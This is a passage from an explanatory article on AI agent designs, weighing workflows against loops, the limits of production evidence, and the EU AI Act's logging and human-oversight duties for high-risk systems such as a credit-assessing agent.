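Builders choose designs and tasks that suit each other. Azure's incidents recur often enough to have fixed playbooks, and Parmar's inventory needs the same steps every time. Claude Code's users mostly write software, where the agent can learn what to fix from a failed test. Success in these settings doesn't show how well any of the designs would work on another's tasks.

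Suppose the shop handles ordinary refunds with a graph and unusual complaints with a loop. The graph will probably make fewer mistakes, even if the loop would have handled ordinary refunds just as well. To compare the designs, the shop would have to assign similar cases to them at random. Defect counts are hard to compare for a similar reason.

Failed projects are also largely missing. *Measuring Agents in Production* covers systems that reached at least a pilot phase, so it can't show how many teams tried a workflow and abandoned it, or how many loops failed before launch. Sixteen of 20 teams chose workflows, which is good evidence of what those builders trusted in 2025, but not of how often each design succeeds.

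### What the EU AI Act requires

The law will also limit which designs some systems can use. The EU AI Act sets extra duties for high-risk AI. According to the National Law Review, this includes systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that decided which customers could pay in instalments might, because it would assess their credit.

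These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into products, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to the leasing association Leaseurope. The amendment keeps the Act's risk-based approach and mainly adjusts deadlines and supervision, according to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

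Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Articles 19 and 26 generally require providers and the organisations using the systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be aware of the tendency to trust automated output too much.

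None of these articles requires a complete plan before a run or human approval of every step. A loop could therefore probably meet the logging duty if software recorded every model reply, tool call and result and stored these records outside the model's context.

Human oversight is harder to achieve. The shop could add a stop button and require a person to confirm each refusal of credit. But the log might show only that the agent read an applicant's payslip and then refused credit, not why. A graph would make the order of the checks clearer, but if a model made the credit decision inside one node, the reasons for it would be just as hard to establish. In either design, oversight would be ineffective if the employee approved every decision out of habit.
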